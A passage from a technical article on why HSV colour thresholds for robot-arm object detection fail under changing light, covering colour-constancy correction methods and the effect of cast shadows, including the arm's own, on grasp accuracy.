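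A change in brightness leaves hue the same in gamma-encoded images too. Except in its darkest part, the sRGB curve has the form *ax*^*p* − *b*. Subtracting one channel from another cancels *b*, and scaling the light by *k* multiplies each difference by *k*^*p*, which cancels in the ratio used to calculate hue. Saturation has *V* alone in its denominator, so *b* does not cancel and saturation changes slightly. For a surface with linear values of (0.50, 0.45, 0.10), halving the light leaves the hue of the saved image at 54.7 degrees and raises its saturation from 0.53 to 0.54.

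To this extent, the common claim that HSV resists changes in lighting is true. It holds when a lamp dims without changing tint, a surface curves away from the light, or a camera changes its exposure, all of which are common. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, found that the red and green channels of one ordinary photograph had a correlation of 0.954, because shading brightens or darkens them together.

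Sridharan and Stone (2009), in *Color Learning and Illumination Invariance on Mobile Robots*, summarise an analysis by Gevers and Smeulders, who assumed white light and surfaces that follow the dichromatic reflection model. Under these assumptions, hue is independent of viewing direction, surface orientation, light intensity and highlights, and saturation is independent of all of these except highlights.

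### When hue changes anyway

White light is the condition that fails most often. The yellow surface with linear values (0.50, 0.45, 0.10) has a hue of 52.5 degrees, or 26 in OpenCV, which is well inside a yellow range of 20 to 35. Suppose that the operator locked the white balance under warm lamps and the room now fills with daylight, which multiplies the channels by 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4. The pixel becomes (0.35, 0.45, 0.14). Green is now the largest channel, and the hue is

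$$60^\circ \times \left(2 + \frac{0.14-0.35}{0.31}\right) \approx 79^\circ$$

or 40 in OpenCV. The whole surface drops out of the mask. Gamma encoding changes the two hues to 27 and 38, with the same outcome. Adjusting the exposure cannot bring the surface back, because hue does not depend on brightness.

The proof also fails when a colour channel clips. A red-orange surface at (0.60, 0.20, 0.10) has a hue of 12 degrees. Four times as much light should give (2.40, 0.80, 0.40), which has the same hue, but the camera clips red at 1.00 and records (1.00, 0.80, 0.40), which has a hue of 40 degrees. In OpenCV the hue moves from 6 to 20, so the yellow rule would now accept the surface.

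In dark areas, the channels differ by so little that noise determines the hue. A pixel with stored RGB values of (6, 4, 3) has a hue of 20 degrees. If noise raises the green value by one grey level, the hue becomes 40 degrees, and if it lowers the value by one, the hue becomes 0. The same change in a pixel 30 times brighter, (180, 120, 90), shifts the hue by only 0.7 degrees. A minimum saturation does not remove such dark pixels, since the one above has a saturation of 0.5. The rule also needs a minimum value, which makes it depend on brightness again.

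White glare adds roughly the same amount *w* to all three channels. The differences between channels stay the same, so the hue does not change, but saturation falls from *C*/*V* to *C*/(*V* + *w*). Adding 0.30 to the yellow surface gives (0.80, 0.75, 0.40), which has the same hue of 52.5 degrees but a saturation of 0.50 instead of 0.80. If the rule requires a saturation of at least 0.60, the mask has a hole at the highlight. In a gamma-encoded image, the hue also shifts by about one degree. Stronger glare clips the red and green channels, and glare from a tinted lamp shifts the hue toward the lamp's colour.

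Some objects have no usable hue. Zhao, Gurudu and colleagues (2022), in *PCB Component Detection using Computer Vision for Hardware Assurance*, note that hue varies less than RGB values when the light fluctuates slightly, but that white, black and grey parts are difficult to detect in HSV. A grey pixel of (200, 200, 200) has a hue of 0° if its red value rises by one and 120° if its green value does. A rule for a white cup or a black connector therefore has to use value and low saturation, but value changes with the strength of the light and saturation changes with its tint.

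### Tests on a synthetic disk and on real arms

Birchfield tested a case that favours hue thresholds, using a synthetic image of an orange disk that was dark on the left and bright on the right. Each mask's score was the area it shared with the true disk divided by the area covered by either, so 1 means a perfect match. A hue threshold scored 1.000, which follows from the proof above because only brightness varied across the disk. A fixed RGB range scored 0.710 because it missed the darkened side. In one of the book's exercises, students repeat the test with a gradient that also shifts the hue.

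Mohammed, Al-Khafaji and Abbas (2023) make a much broader claim in *Smart Robot Vision for a Pick and Place Robotic System*, reporting 93.83% accuracy in identifying the shape and colour of wooden pieces at 5 to 7,000 lux. Their robot has an easier task than finding a block on a cluttered table, because a sensor stops the conveyor belt with each piece in nearly the same place. The software then reads the hue of a single pixel, which the researchers positioned by trial and error to fall on every piece.

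Mohammed and colleagues chose their hue ranges from 324 images that spanned the same 5 to 7,000 lux. Their webcam almost certainly adjusted its own exposure, as Cowling's cameras did, and this probably compensated for much of the variation in light. With locked camera settings, a surface just below clipping at 7,000 lux would have a stored value of about 2 out of 255 at 5 lux, too dark for a stable hue.

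The lux range also doesn't describe the tint of the light. Mohammed and colleagues classify OpenCV hues from 4 to 18 as orange, 19 to 32 as yellow and 33 to 80 as green. These ranges would therefore label the yellow surface in the example above green under the bluish light, and the red-orange one yellow when overexposed. The 93.83% result is good evidence that hue can identify a few well-separated colours at very different light levels when the camera adapts, but weak evidence that the ranges would work under lamps of another colour.

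Other builders report success without varying the light. Perera and colleagues report a task success rate of 97% but no test under changed lighting, and they do not state how many attempts the figure covers. Ngo (2023), in *Using an HSV-based Approach for Detecting and Grasping an Object*, chose the HSV ranges for an industrial arm in an image editor, converted them to OpenCV's scale and adjusted them until the result looked right. Ngo ran the experiments in a laboratory with stable brightness, and the arm first turned away so it would not block the camera's view. These results show that the method works where the operator controls the light, and its low cost makes it attractive in those settings.

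### Football robots in daylight

Robot football provides better evidence about changing light, because teams moved colour-based robots between halls and had to recalibrate them each time. The field, goals and ball had standard colours, and each robot found them with a colour table, which assigns a label such as "orange" or "green" to each possible pixel value. According to Sridharan and Stone, making a table took hours of labelling images by hand. The hand labels covered only 5 to 10% of possible colours, and software filled in the rest.

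Mayer, Utz and Kraetzschmar, in *Playing Robot Soccer under Natural Light*, measured how far the colours move. They used the same carpet, goals and balls in three settings: a hall in Munich in the evening under fluorescent lamps, the same hall by day with sunlight through tinted windows, and a laboratory in Ulm with windows on one side. For each setting they set HSV ranges by hand, then calculated the average hue of the pixels in each range, in degrees:

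| Object | Fluorescent lamps | Daylight, tinted windows | Daylight from one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green carpet | 151 | 193 | 176 |
| Blue goal | 210 | 218 | 206 |
| Yellow goal | 44 | 78 | 64 |
| Orange ball | 4 | 352 | 5 |

The yellow goal's hue shifted by 34 degrees between evening and day. Its standard deviation in the evening was only 3.2 degrees, so a threshold range extending three standard deviations either side of the evening mean, from about 34 to 54 degrees, would have missed both daylight averages. The blue goal's hue shifted by at most 8 degrees from its evening value, so a robot in that hall could have kept finding the blue goal while losing the yellow one.

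Measuring colours only inside hand-set ranges is slightly circular, because pixels outside a range are left out of the average. Mayer and colleagues therefore outlined the objects by hand in some images and repeated the calculation. The yellow goal's hue still varied, with values of 44, 74 and 65 degrees, so the shifts were not just an effect of the chosen ranges.

The light could also change faster than anyone could retune the robot. When a cloud covered the sun, the carpet's average colour went from (81, 190, 168) to (88, 149, 155) within 14 minutes, a shift in hue from about 168 to 185 degrees. With a fixed calibration, the robot labelled almost the whole carpet green before the change but left noticeable parts unlabelled afterwards.

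Mayer and colleagues found no hand-set calibration that could reliably separate the robots' cyan markers from the field's white borders in daylight. Under fluorescent light, the border's RGB value was (255, 255, 255) and the marker's was (199, 255, 255). Daylight through the tinted glass turned part of the border into (150, 221, 255), which made it more saturated (0.41) than the marker had been the evening before (0.22). The marker also changed, to (117, 226, 255), which was close to the border's new colour.

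### Colour tables that adapt

Researchers responded with colour tables that update themselves. Kaufmann, Reichle and colleagues observe in *An Unsupervised Approach for Adaptive Color Segmentation* that a fixed calibration is unlikely to perform well in natural light. An early system by Jüngel tracked a reference colour and shifted the ranges of all other colours by the same amount. Sridharan and Stone object that colours do not all shift equally, and the Munich measurements support them. Between evening and day, green shifted by +42 degrees, yellow by +34, blue by +8 and orange by −12.

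Sridharan and Stone had their four-legged robots learn each colour separately. Each robot started with the positions, sizes and colour names of the objects on the field. It walked to places from which it could see them and built a statistical model of each colour in about six minutes. It also stored histograms of the colours in its surroundings and how much these normally differed from one another. If a new image's histogram differed from the stored ones by much more than this, the software treated it as a substantial change in lighting and switched to another set of colour models or learned a new one. For small changes, it gradually updated the existing models with new pixels from known objects.

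They then timed the robot as it found an object and walked to it, with 15 trials per condition:

| Change of light | Adaptation in use | Average time (s) | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6.2 | 0 |
| Gradual | Large changes only | 31.7 | 9 |
| Gradual | Large and small changes | 6.2 | 0 |
| Sudden | Small changes only | 45.1 | 13 |
| Sudden | Large and small changes | 9.7 | 0 |
| Sudden, then gradual | Large and small changes | 10.3 | 0 |

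This experiment varied both the brightness and the colour temperature of the light, from about 400 to 1,600 lux and from 2,300 to 4,000 K. The robot never failed when it used both kinds of adaptation. After a sudden change in the light, it needed about 3.5 seconds more to confirm the change.

In the trials with sudden lighting changes, the robot had already learned colour models for lighting similar to each new condition, so it only had to select the right set. A completely new kind of light would have required another round of learning. The method also needs objects of known colour in known places. A table-top robot can use a few coloured stickers for this, but not the blocks it is looking for if they might be anywhere.

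### Retuning, adaptive thresholds and wider ranges

Retuning the thresholds at each site is still the most common fix. It works best when the operator collects images in the brightest, dimmest, warmest and coolest light the robot will work in, instead of adjusting sliders on one live picture. The operator outlines the object in each image and plots its hue, saturation and value against those of everything else in view. If the two sets overlap, as the cyan markers and white borders did, no fixed range will separate them, and the operator needs a different lamp, a different background or a differently coloured object. Correcting for the colour of the light before applying the threshold can also bring the object's hue back into the threshold range.

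An adaptive threshold is one that the software recalculates for each image. Mohammed and colleagues used one to outline their wooden pieces. They applied it to the saturation channel, where a coloured piece stands out from a grey belt. A standard way to choose such a threshold is Otsu's method. It tries every possible threshold *t*, which splits the pixels into two groups with shares *w*₀ and *w*₁ and average values μ₀ and μ₁, and selects the one that maximises

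$$w_0\,w_1\,(\mu_0-\mu_1)^2$$

This places the threshold between the object and the background even if both have become paler. But the formula produces a threshold even when the table is empty. The mask then consists of wood grain, dirt or the edge of a shadow, so the software also needs limits on the size and shape of a valid object.

For hue, a simple alternative is to mount a patch of the same paint or plastic as the object where the camera can always see it. The software measures the patch in each frame and centres the hue range on the patch's hue. Because the patch and the object share a material, their hues shift together, which avoids the weakness in Jüngel's system. The patch must be under the same light as the object, so this does not help when the arm shades only one of them.

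Widening the ranges is the quickest fix but also the most likely to cause new errors. The yellow block in the first section had an OpenCV hue of 23 in the morning and 18 in the warm afternoon light, while the yellow surface in bluish light reached 40. To accept all of these hues, the range has to widen from 20–35 to 18–40. In ordinary light, it then accepts a lime-green object at (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), with a hue of about 38. Mayer and colleagues found the same conflict in their daylight calibrations, where the ranges for different colours grew and moved closer together. In the laboratory, they had lowered the limits for dark pixels so far that the software labelled parts of the background blue, yet it still missed the shaded yellow goal from a distance.

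Requiring several frames to agree before acting removes some false detections. Mohan and colleagues' software found the hand by skin colour, then recognised its gesture. Changes in light and nearby skin-coloured objects caused errors in live use, so the team accepted a gesture only when a series of recent frames agreed. This reduced false detections but increased missed ones. It also doesn't remove a false detection that stays still, such as the table. A pale wooden surface with RGB values of (0.80, 0.68, 0.50) has an OpenCV hue of 18 and a saturation of 0.38. If the operator extends the yellow range down to 18 and lowers the minimum saturation to 0.30 to fill the holes left by glare, the table is detected as yellow. It is then the largest region in the image, so the arm reaches for its middle.

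## Correcting for the colour of the light

If a colour rule fails because the light has changed tint, software can try to remove the tint before applying the rule. Many colour-constancy algorithms do this in two steps, as Yamada and Okuno (2026) explain in *Effects of the retina-inspired light intensity encoding on color discrimination performance*. They estimate the colour of the light, then compute the image that white light would have produced. If *ê* is the estimated illuminant, the second step divides each channel by it:

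$$f'_c(x) = \hat e_G\,\frac{f_c(x)}{\hat e_c}$$

The factor *ê*_G leaves the green channel unchanged, which roughly preserves brightness. In the previous section, daylight multiplied the channels of a yellow surface by 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4 and moved its hue from 52.5 to 79 degrees. Dividing by the same three numbers restores the original hue and channel values (0.50, 0.45, 0.10).

Dividing out the colour of the light requires linear sensor values. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, tried it on finished sRGB photographs and got inadequate results, because a camera applies tone curves and other colour adjustments after its own white balance. Reversing the gamma curve before dividing removes only part of that processing, so raw images are the better input where the camera provides them.

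### White-patch and grey-world

The white-patch method assumes that something in the scene reflects red, green and blue equally and more strongly than anything else, such as a sheet of white paper. It takes the largest value in each channel as the colour of the light:

$$\hat e_c = \max_x f_c(x)$$

Grey-world, which some cameras use for automatic white balance, assumes instead that the scene averages out to grey. For an image of *N* pixels, its estimate is

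$$\hat e_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x f_c(x)$$

Shades-of-grey includes both grey-world and white-patch as special cases. It raises the pixel values to a power *p*, averages them and takes the *p*-th root. With *p* = 1 this is grey-world, and as *p* increases the brightest pixels dominate and the result approaches white-patch. Another variant, grey-edge, averages the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a large uniform area counts only along its border.

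### Measuring the error

The usual score for an estimate is the angular error, the angle between the estimated illuminant and the true one when both are treated as arrows in red-green-blue space. Chang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *GCC*, write it as

$$\theta = \arccos\!\left(\frac{\hat{\mathbf e}\cdot\mathbf e}{|\hat{\mathbf e}|\,|\mathbf e|}\right)$$

Angular error ignores brightness, because making the light brighter lengthens its colour vector without changing the direction. *Improved Mapping Between Illuminations and Sensors for RAW Images* (2025) gives an example of two colours that differ only by a factor of 1.5 in brightness. The angular error between them is zero, although their root-mean-square difference is about 20%.

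To see what a large error does, suppose that a red mat with linear values of (0.60, 0.20, 0.10) covers 60% of the view under white light, and a grey table at (0.40, 0.40, 0.40) fills the rest. A yellow object lies on the table and is too small to affect the average, which is

$$0.6\,(0.60,\,0.20,\,0.10) + 0.4\,(0.40,\,0.40,\,0.40) = (0.52,\,0.28,\,0.22)$$

Grey-world takes this reddish average for the colour of the light. The true light is (1, 1, 1), so the angular error is

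$$\arccos\!\left(\frac{0.52+0.28+0.22}{\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{0.52^2+0.28^2+0.22^2}}\right) \approx 21^\circ$$

The correction then multiplies red by 0.28/0.52 = 0.54 and blue by 0.28/0.22 = 1.27. The yellow object changes from (0.50, 0.45, 0.10) to (0.27, 0.45, 0.13), and its hue moves from 52.5 degrees to about 94, or 47 on OpenCV's scale. A yellow range of 20 to 35 on that scale includes the object's hue before the correction but not after. The grey table turns blue, with a hue of about 202 degrees and a saturation of 0.58, so a rule for blue objects might match the entire table.

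White-patch does better here but still fails. The largest value in each channel is 0.60 for red (from the mat), 0.45 for green (from the yellow object) and 0.40 for blue (from the table). These values give an error of 10 degrees and a corrected hue of 73. A small white card would make the white-patch estimate exact, but would hardly change the grey-world average.

### Why tabletops are difficult

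A photograph of a street contains hundreds of surfaces whose colours partly cancel out when averaged, but a robot's table may have only two or three large surfaces. *SAFE* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which nearly every pixel has a similar hue, so no other colours help distinguish a red surface from red light.

The robot also changes the mix of colours in view as it works. When the red mat fills 20% of the view, the grey-world error is only 6 degrees and the yellow object's corrected hue is 67, just inside the range. If a wrist camera descends until the mat fills the view, the error grows to 36 degrees, so the correction is least reliable just before the grasp.

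People have less trouble with such scenes, although their colour constancy is imperfect too. According to *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy* (2020), studies disagree on how constant human colour vision is. Vision scientists also define colour constancy as judging the colours of objects consistently, rather than as estimating the light. People can look around the room, see the lamp, and notice that a banana or their own hand has an odd tint, whereas grey-world uses none of these cues. A robot could use some of them, since it knows the colour of its own gripper, but the gripper is a good reference only when the same light falls on it and on the object.

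### Learned estimators

A learned estimator uses patterns from training photographs instead of the fixed assumption. Most of these photographs include a colour chart, whose grey patches show the true colour of the light. Researchers hide the chart when they test the estimator.

Barron (2015), in *Convolutional Color Constancy*, borrowed training techniques from object detection. The two tasks are similar because of how logarithms behave. If the light multiplies red by *g*_R and green by *g*_G, then

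$$\log\frac{g_R R}{g_G G} = \log\frac{R}{G} + \log\frac{g_R}{g_G}$$

The last term is the same for every pixel, so changing the colour of the light shifts a plot of the image's colours on logarithmic axes without changing its shape. The model only has to find the shift. FFCC is a faster successor to this model. FC4, another widely used network, makes a separate estimate for each part of the image and gives more weight to the parts it has learned are most reliable. It should give a white label much more weight than a blank red mat.

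Chang and colleagues' GCC uses an image generator to paint a colour chart into the photograph, lit to match the scene, and then estimates the light's colour from the chart's grey patches. Lee and colleagues' SAFE is a tiny network for scenes with few colours. It measures how varied the colours are and weights each cue accordingly.

The table shows mean angular errors in degrees, from Chang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues. The first three columns use the Gehler-Shi dataset, which has 568 photographs from two cameras. The last column uses 1,271 photographs with few colours. C4 chains several FC4-type networks.

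| Method | Known cameras | Worst quarter of images | New cameras | Few colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-patch | 7.55 | 16.12 | 7.55 | 5.99 |
| Grey-world | 6.36 | 10.58 | 6.36 | 6.78 |
| FC4 | 1.65 | 3.78 | 3.02 | 2.48 |
| C4 | 1.35 | 3.21 | 2.73 | 2.23 |
| GCC | 1.91 | 3.46 | 2.35 | – |
| SAFE | 2.23 | 5.24 | – | 1.94 |

For the yellow object, an error of 2 degrees in the estimated light colour shifts the corrected hue by at most about 6 degrees, which is harmless. An error of 5 degrees can move the hue as low as 40 degrees or as high as 68 (20 and 34 in OpenCV), and these limits span almost the full yellow range. On photographs with few colours, the error on the worst quarter of images averaged 4.66 degrees for SAFE and 5.57 for FC4. A good learned estimator would therefore keep the yellow object within its range in most images, but not all.

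Most learned estimators also depend on the camera that took their training images. FC4's error nearly doubled on new cameras. *CCMNet* (Kim, Afifi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving the network the colour matrices that the manufacturer calibrated for each camera. Its supplement reports mean errors of 1.68, 2.23 and 2.32 degrees on three standard datasets. A builder whose webcam provides neither raw images nor these matrices cannot expect errors this low.

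Dim or strongly coloured light causes much larger errors. On one dataset of night scenes, *RL-AWB* (2026) reports a mean error of 11.8 degrees for FC4 and 3.81 for FFCC. For *CHROMA-MILL* (2026), Riubrogent-Comas, Serrano-Lozano and colleagues photographed 50 scenes under red, green, blue and white LEDs at eleven brightness levels, and mixed the images to simulate further colours. Without correction, the DSLR images had a mean angular colour error of 23.2 degrees. Pipelines that combined a brightening network with FC4 or FFCC raised it to between 25 and 28 degrees. A network that corrected brightness and colour together reduced it to 11.5, but in the darkest images its error was 25.8 degrees, compared with 23.3 without correction.

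### Measuring the light with a card or chart

A robot that works at a fixed table can measure the colour of the light rather than guess it, if the grey card from the white-balance setup stays in view. In every frame, the software can take the card's average pixel value as the illuminant, but it should discard readings in which any channel clips.

A colour chart allows a more accurate correction. The common version has 24 painted patches with known colours. The software finds the 3 × 3 matrix **M** that brings the measured values **p**ᵢ closest to the reference values **q**ᵢ:

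$$\min_{\mathbf M}\sum_{i=1}^{24}\left\lVert \mathbf M\,\mathbf p_i - \mathbf q_i\right\rVert^2$$

A full matrix can compensate for overlap between the camera's colour filters, for example by subtracting some of the green reading from the red, which three separate gains cannot do. The benefit may be small. Funt, Barnard and Martin (1998) note in *Is Machine Colour Constancy Good Enough?* that three gains work almost as well under typical lights, and very well with a camera like theirs, whose filters overlap little.

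*Illuminant-Adaptive 3D Lookup Tables for Camera Color Correction* (2026) tests colour correction for scenes where no white reference can be placed, by adding errors of a size typical of FC4 to the true light colour. These errors made the final colours less accurate. The best correction method reduced the average visible colour difference by only 3 to 9% compared with its closest competitor, so better colour mapping did little to make up for a poor estimate of the light.

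### When one correction for the whole image is not enough

A measurement of the light's colour that is exact at one point on the table may be wrong at another. *Revisiting Image Fusion for Multi-Illuminant White-Balance Correction* (2025) gives the everyday example of a room with both lamps and a window. Suppose warm lamplight of (1.0, 0.8, 0.5) reaches the left end of a table and daylight of (0.7, 1.0, 1.4) reaches the right. If the whole image is divided by their average, (0.85, 0.90, 0.95), a yellow block on the left has a hue of 39 degrees and an identical block on the right has a hue of 75. Both hues are outside the yellow range, the first towards orange and the second towards green.

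One remedy for mixed lighting is to estimate the light separately in each part of the image. Chang and colleagues divided images into a 4 × 4 grid and painted a virtual colour chart into each cell. On one smartphone dataset, their mean error was 2.05 degrees under a single light and 3.44 under several, compared with 2.35 under several for a network trained on mixed lighting. However, smaller cells contain fewer colours, and a cell filled by the red mat gives the estimator almost no information about the light. For a fixed table, several grey cards are more reliable.

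Yamada and Okuno tested a local method that makes no estimate of the light at all. Their version of retinex, a model inspired by human vision, takes the logarithm of each channel and subtracts a widely blurred copy from a slightly blurred one:

$$X_c = g_{\text{small}} * \log f_c \;-\; g_{\text{large}} * \log f_c$$

Here *g* is a Gaussian blur and the asterisk means applying it to the image. Light that is uniform across the wide blur adds the same amount to both terms, so it cancels out.

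They photographed green, yellow, blue and red drink cartons under 17 LED settings, most with different colours on the left and right. They scored each pair of cartons by dividing the squared difference between the average hues by the sum of the variances, so a higher score means the colours are easier to tell apart. For yellow and green, grey-world scored 5.5 and the best retinex setting scored 20.2. With poor settings, retinex could do worse than grey-world. For red and yellow, grey-world scored 27.2 and retinex without the logarithm scored 3.6.

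Retinex also makes the grey-world error, but on a smaller scale. Yamada and Okuno point out that its output depends on the average colour around the object. If a robot moves a yellow block from the grey table to the red mat, the block's computed colour changes even though the light stays the same.

Light that bounces off coloured surfaces creates a similar problem close to the object. For example, the side of a white box next to the red mat might receive white light of (1, 1, 1) plus (0.18, 0.06, 0.03) reflected from the mat. The light on that side is 3.4 degrees redder than the light on the top, so a correction based on the lamp leaves the side slightly pink, with a saturation of 0.13. This matters most for rules that find white or grey objects by their low saturation.

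Clipped pixels come out the wrong colour after correction, even if the estimate of the light is right. Under warm light of (1.0, 0.8, 0.5), an overexposed white card should give (1.26, 1.01, 0.63), but the camera clips this to (1.00, 1.00, 0.63). Dividing by the true light then gives (1.00, 1.25, 1.26), which is cyan. If white-patch used that card as its white, its estimate of the light would also be off by 6 degrees. Lee and colleagues therefore leave out pixels above 98% of the maximum intensity when they look for the brightest colours.

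The last case is light with such a narrow band of wavelengths that different surfaces look alike. A low-pressure sodium lamp emits almost only one shade of yellow, so surfaces under it differ only in how much of that yellow they reflect, and the image shows differences in brightness but not in colour. If two objects give the same three pixel values, any formula applied to those values gives the same result for both, so the only remedy is a different lamp.

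White LEDs and fluorescent tubes cause a milder version of this problem, because two lamps of the same tint can have different spectra, and the same paint can then look different under each. *Beyond CCT* (2026) adds a sensor that measures the light in several wavelength bands, so the software can choose a matrix for the actual spectrum. In simulation, this reduced the mean colour error from 1.89 to 1.20 degrees.

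### Does correction improve object recognition?

Funt and colleagues put the question to a direct test in 1998. They photographed 11 colourful objects under five lights and tried to identify each object from its colours alone. For each image they made a histogram, which counts how many pixels fall into each of 256 colour bins. They compared the histogram *T* of a new image with the stored histogram *M* of each object, using the overlap

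$$H(T,M) = \frac{\sum_j \min(T_j, M_j)}{\sum_j M_j}$$

The object with the largest overlap was the match. The new images showed the objects in different positions and usually under a different light, and Funt and colleagues corrected them in various ways before matching:

| Correction | Correct first match |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4% |
| Grey-world | 46.4% |
| Small neural network | 61.4% |
| Gamut mapping | 67.3% |
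| White-patch | 67.7% |
| Division by the measured light | 92.3% |
| None needed (same light) | 97.7% |

Gamut mapping rules out every light under which the colours in the image would be impossible, then picks one of the rest. Every correction helped, but Funt and colleagues concluded that machine colour constancy was not good enough. Correcting with the measured light gave results close to those under unchanged light, so the weak step was estimating the light rather than dividing by it.

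The conditions were favourable, with objects on black cloth, one colour of light at a time and no clipped pixels. White-patch scored well partly because no pixels were clipped. When Funt and colleagues simulated ordinary exposure, its colour errors grew much faster than those of the other methods.

*Illuminant estimation for object recognition* later repeated the experiment with a newer estimator and came close to the results with measured light. Modern recognition networks use shape and texture as well as colour, and they are less sensitive to tint but still affected by it. When Afifi and Brown tested six networks from the 2010s on ordinary photographs with simulated white-balance errors, the networks' accuracy fell by 10 to 11 percentage points. Two networks that label each pixel of a scene lost only 2 to 3 points of pixel accuracy.

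Another test used about 15,000 images, made by processing 518 raw photographs with real camera settings. The network AlexNet recognised 79.2% of objects with correct white balance and 73.4% with wrong settings. Correcting the images first, with a method designed for finished photographs, raised the lower figure to 77.2%. Training the network on images with colour casts raised it to 78.8% without correcting the test images.

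These results suggest that correction helps a learned model when it makes new images more like the training images. The same reasoning explains why, in *Improving the color accuracy of lighting estimation models* (2025), white-balancing only the test images improved a pretrained model and adding colour variation to its training made it worse. It also means correction can do harm if the training images were uncorrected, which is why Cowling advised against changing camera settings after training. *AdaptiveISP* (2024), which chooses processing steps to help an object detector, selected white balance for some images and other steps for others.

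Newer models may need less colour correction. In *AppCon-Bench*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) showed people and 12 vision-language models a rendered object and asked which of two others had the same material. When the light differed between the reference and the choices, the best model was right 79.9% of the time and people 77.3%. When the shape differed instead, the best model was right 74.1% of the time and people 83.1%. The test varied gloss and metallic appearance and used natural lighting, so it does not show that the model would recognise a yellow block under a blue lamp.

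## Handling shadows, including the robot's own

A single colour correction assumes that the same light falls on the whole scene, and a shadow breaks that assumption. A cast shadow forms where an object blocks light on its way to another surface. Hu, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Deep Shadows*, write the brightness of a matte surface as

$$I = \rho\,(S_{\text{dir}} + S_{\text{amb}})$$

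where ρ is the fraction of light that the surface reflects, *S*_dir is the light arriving straight from the main lamp and *S*_amb is the light from everything else. In full shadow, or umbra, *S*_dir is zero. Around it lies partial shadow, or penumbra, where part of the lamp is still visible and *S*_dir falls off gradually. Neither is completely black, because *S*_amb remains.

A larger lamp gives the shadow a wider soft edge, or penumbra. If a lamp of width *w* hangs a distance *D* above the gripper, and the gripper is at height *h* above the table, the penumbra is *wh*/*D* wide. With a 600 mm panel 1.5 m above it, a gripper 100 mm above the table casts a shadow with soft edges 40 mm wide, so a 30 mm finger casts no full shadow. At a height of 10 mm, the edges shrink to 4 mm and the same finger casts a full shadow about 26 mm wide. The shadow therefore becomes darker and sharper as the gripper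 approaches the table.

A shadow also changes a surface's apparent colour if the remaining light has a different tint from the blocked light. Suppose a warm lamp supplies (1.0, 0.8, 0.5) in red, green and blue, a window adds a weaker (0.175, 0.25, 0.35), and the camera's white balance matches the total. Outside the shadow, the yellow surface from the earlier sections has its usual linear values of (0.50, 0.45, 0.10). Blocking the lamp removes 85% of the red light but only 59% of the blue, which reduces the surface's values to (0.074, 0.107, 0.041). Its hue shifts from 52.5 degrees (yellow) to about 90 degrees (yellowish green).

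### The robot's own shadow

The shadow of a shelf stays in one place, so an operator can move the work or retune the thresholds around it. The shadow of the robot's arm moves whenever the arm does. For a small lamp at height *H* and horizontal position *x*_L, a point on the gripper at position *x* and height *h* casts its shadow at a horizontal distance of

$$d = (x - x_L)\,\frac{h}{H-h}$$

from the spot directly below it. With the lamp 500 mm to one side and 1,000 mm above the table, a gripper at a height of 200 mm casts its shadow 125 mm away. At a height of 20 mm, the distance is only 10 mm. The shadow closes in on the grasp point just as it becomes darkest, and a picture that was clean at the start of the reach can be badly shaded at the end.

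The shadow is also correlated with the robot's actions. In demonstrations recorded under one lamp, it always approaches the object from the same side, at a distance that depends on the gripper's height. A policy trained on those demonstrations could learn to rely on this pattern, which would change if the lamp were moved.

Some research leaves shadows out. In *Next-Best-View Estimation based on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Active Object Classification*, Korbach, Solbach and colleagues (2021) simulated an arm that turns objects in front of a camera. They disabled shadows so that the objects could not shade themselves.

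### How a shadow becomes a grasp error

The simplest failure occurs when the shadow covers part of the object. In the example above, the brightest channel of the yellow surface falls from 188 to 92 in a saved image, so a rule with a minimum value of 100 drops the shaded pixels. Lowering the minimum does not recover them, because their OpenCV hue has moved from 26 to 45, outside the yellow range of 20 to 35. Losing these pixels moves the centre of the mask away from the shadow, so if the robot keeps measuring as it descends, the block appears to move away from the approaching shadow.

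Another failure comes from background subtraction, which compares each frame with a stored picture of the empty table and reports the pixels that differ. If a shadow lowers the table's brightness from 150 to 90, software that looks for differences of at least 30 will count the shadow as an object. Sanin, Sanderson and Lovell (2012), in *Shadow Detection*, explain that this is so common in video of people and traffic because a shadow moves with the object that casts it, differs from the background by a similar amount and can be just as large. A robot can use its joint angles to mask out its own arm, but that leaves the arm's shadow in the picture.

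When a shadow touches the object, the software can merge the two into one region. Let the object cover 40 × 40 pixels and the shadow 20 × 40 pixels on its right. Measured from the object's left edge, the object's centre is at 20 pixels and the shadow's is at 50. The centre of the merged region is their average, weighted by area:

$$\frac{1600 \times 20 + 800 \times 50}{2400} = 30 \text{ pixels}$$

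The centre has shifted by 10 pixels, or 5 mm at 0.5 mm per pixel. The object is 20 mm wide, so a gripper that opens to 30 mm has 5 mm to spare on each side. If the gripper closes along the direction of the shift, one finger comes down on the object's edge, and if it closes at right angles, it grips the object off-centre. The merged region is also longer than it is wide, so software that aligns the gripper with the longer side will do so even for a square block, which has no longer side.

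Merging a shadow with an object moves the object's estimated centre towards the shadow, while losing the object's shaded pixels moves it away. No fixed offset can correct both errors, and both can occur on the same table when the objects differ in colour.

Santos, Schreurs and colleagues (2024), in *Integration of Artificial Vision and Image Processing*, used a low-cost camera to locate objects for an industrial arm. Their software keeps the dark pixels of a greyscale image, fits rectangles to them and accepts the largest if its area is between 3,000 and 7,000 pixels. If not, it raises the brightness threshold by 2 and tries again. Each increase admits lighter pixels, which can include shadow. The location was never more than a few millimetres off, but that was enough to prevent a pick. They list the object's shadow and the visible side of the object among the main causes. Some picks failed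 even when the centre looked right on screen, so calibration and the gripper's narrow opening may also have contributed.

### Moving the lamp or taking the picture earlier

Adding a lamp brought Santos and colleagues' recognition rate close to 100%, but the lamp also cast shadows, depending on its angle to the camera. The best position for avoiding visible shadows is next to the lens. In coaxial lighting, a half-silvered mirror sends the light along the camera's line of sight, so the lamp reaches every point the camera can see, and the arm's shadow is hidden behind the arm. Shadows from other lights remain, and flat shiny surfaces reflect the lamp's light straight back into the lens. Lamps on several sides make each shadow lighter but produce more of them.

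Software can combine pictures taken under different lamps. Agrawal, Sun and colleagues (2009), in *Vision Guided Robot System for Picking Objects By Casting Shadows*, mounted a camera on a robot arm with eight LED flashes around the lens. The camera takes one picture with each flash and one with none, which the software subtracts from the others to remove the room light. It then keeps the largest value at each pixel:

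$$D_{\max}(x) = \max_{i=1\ldots 8} D_i(x)$$

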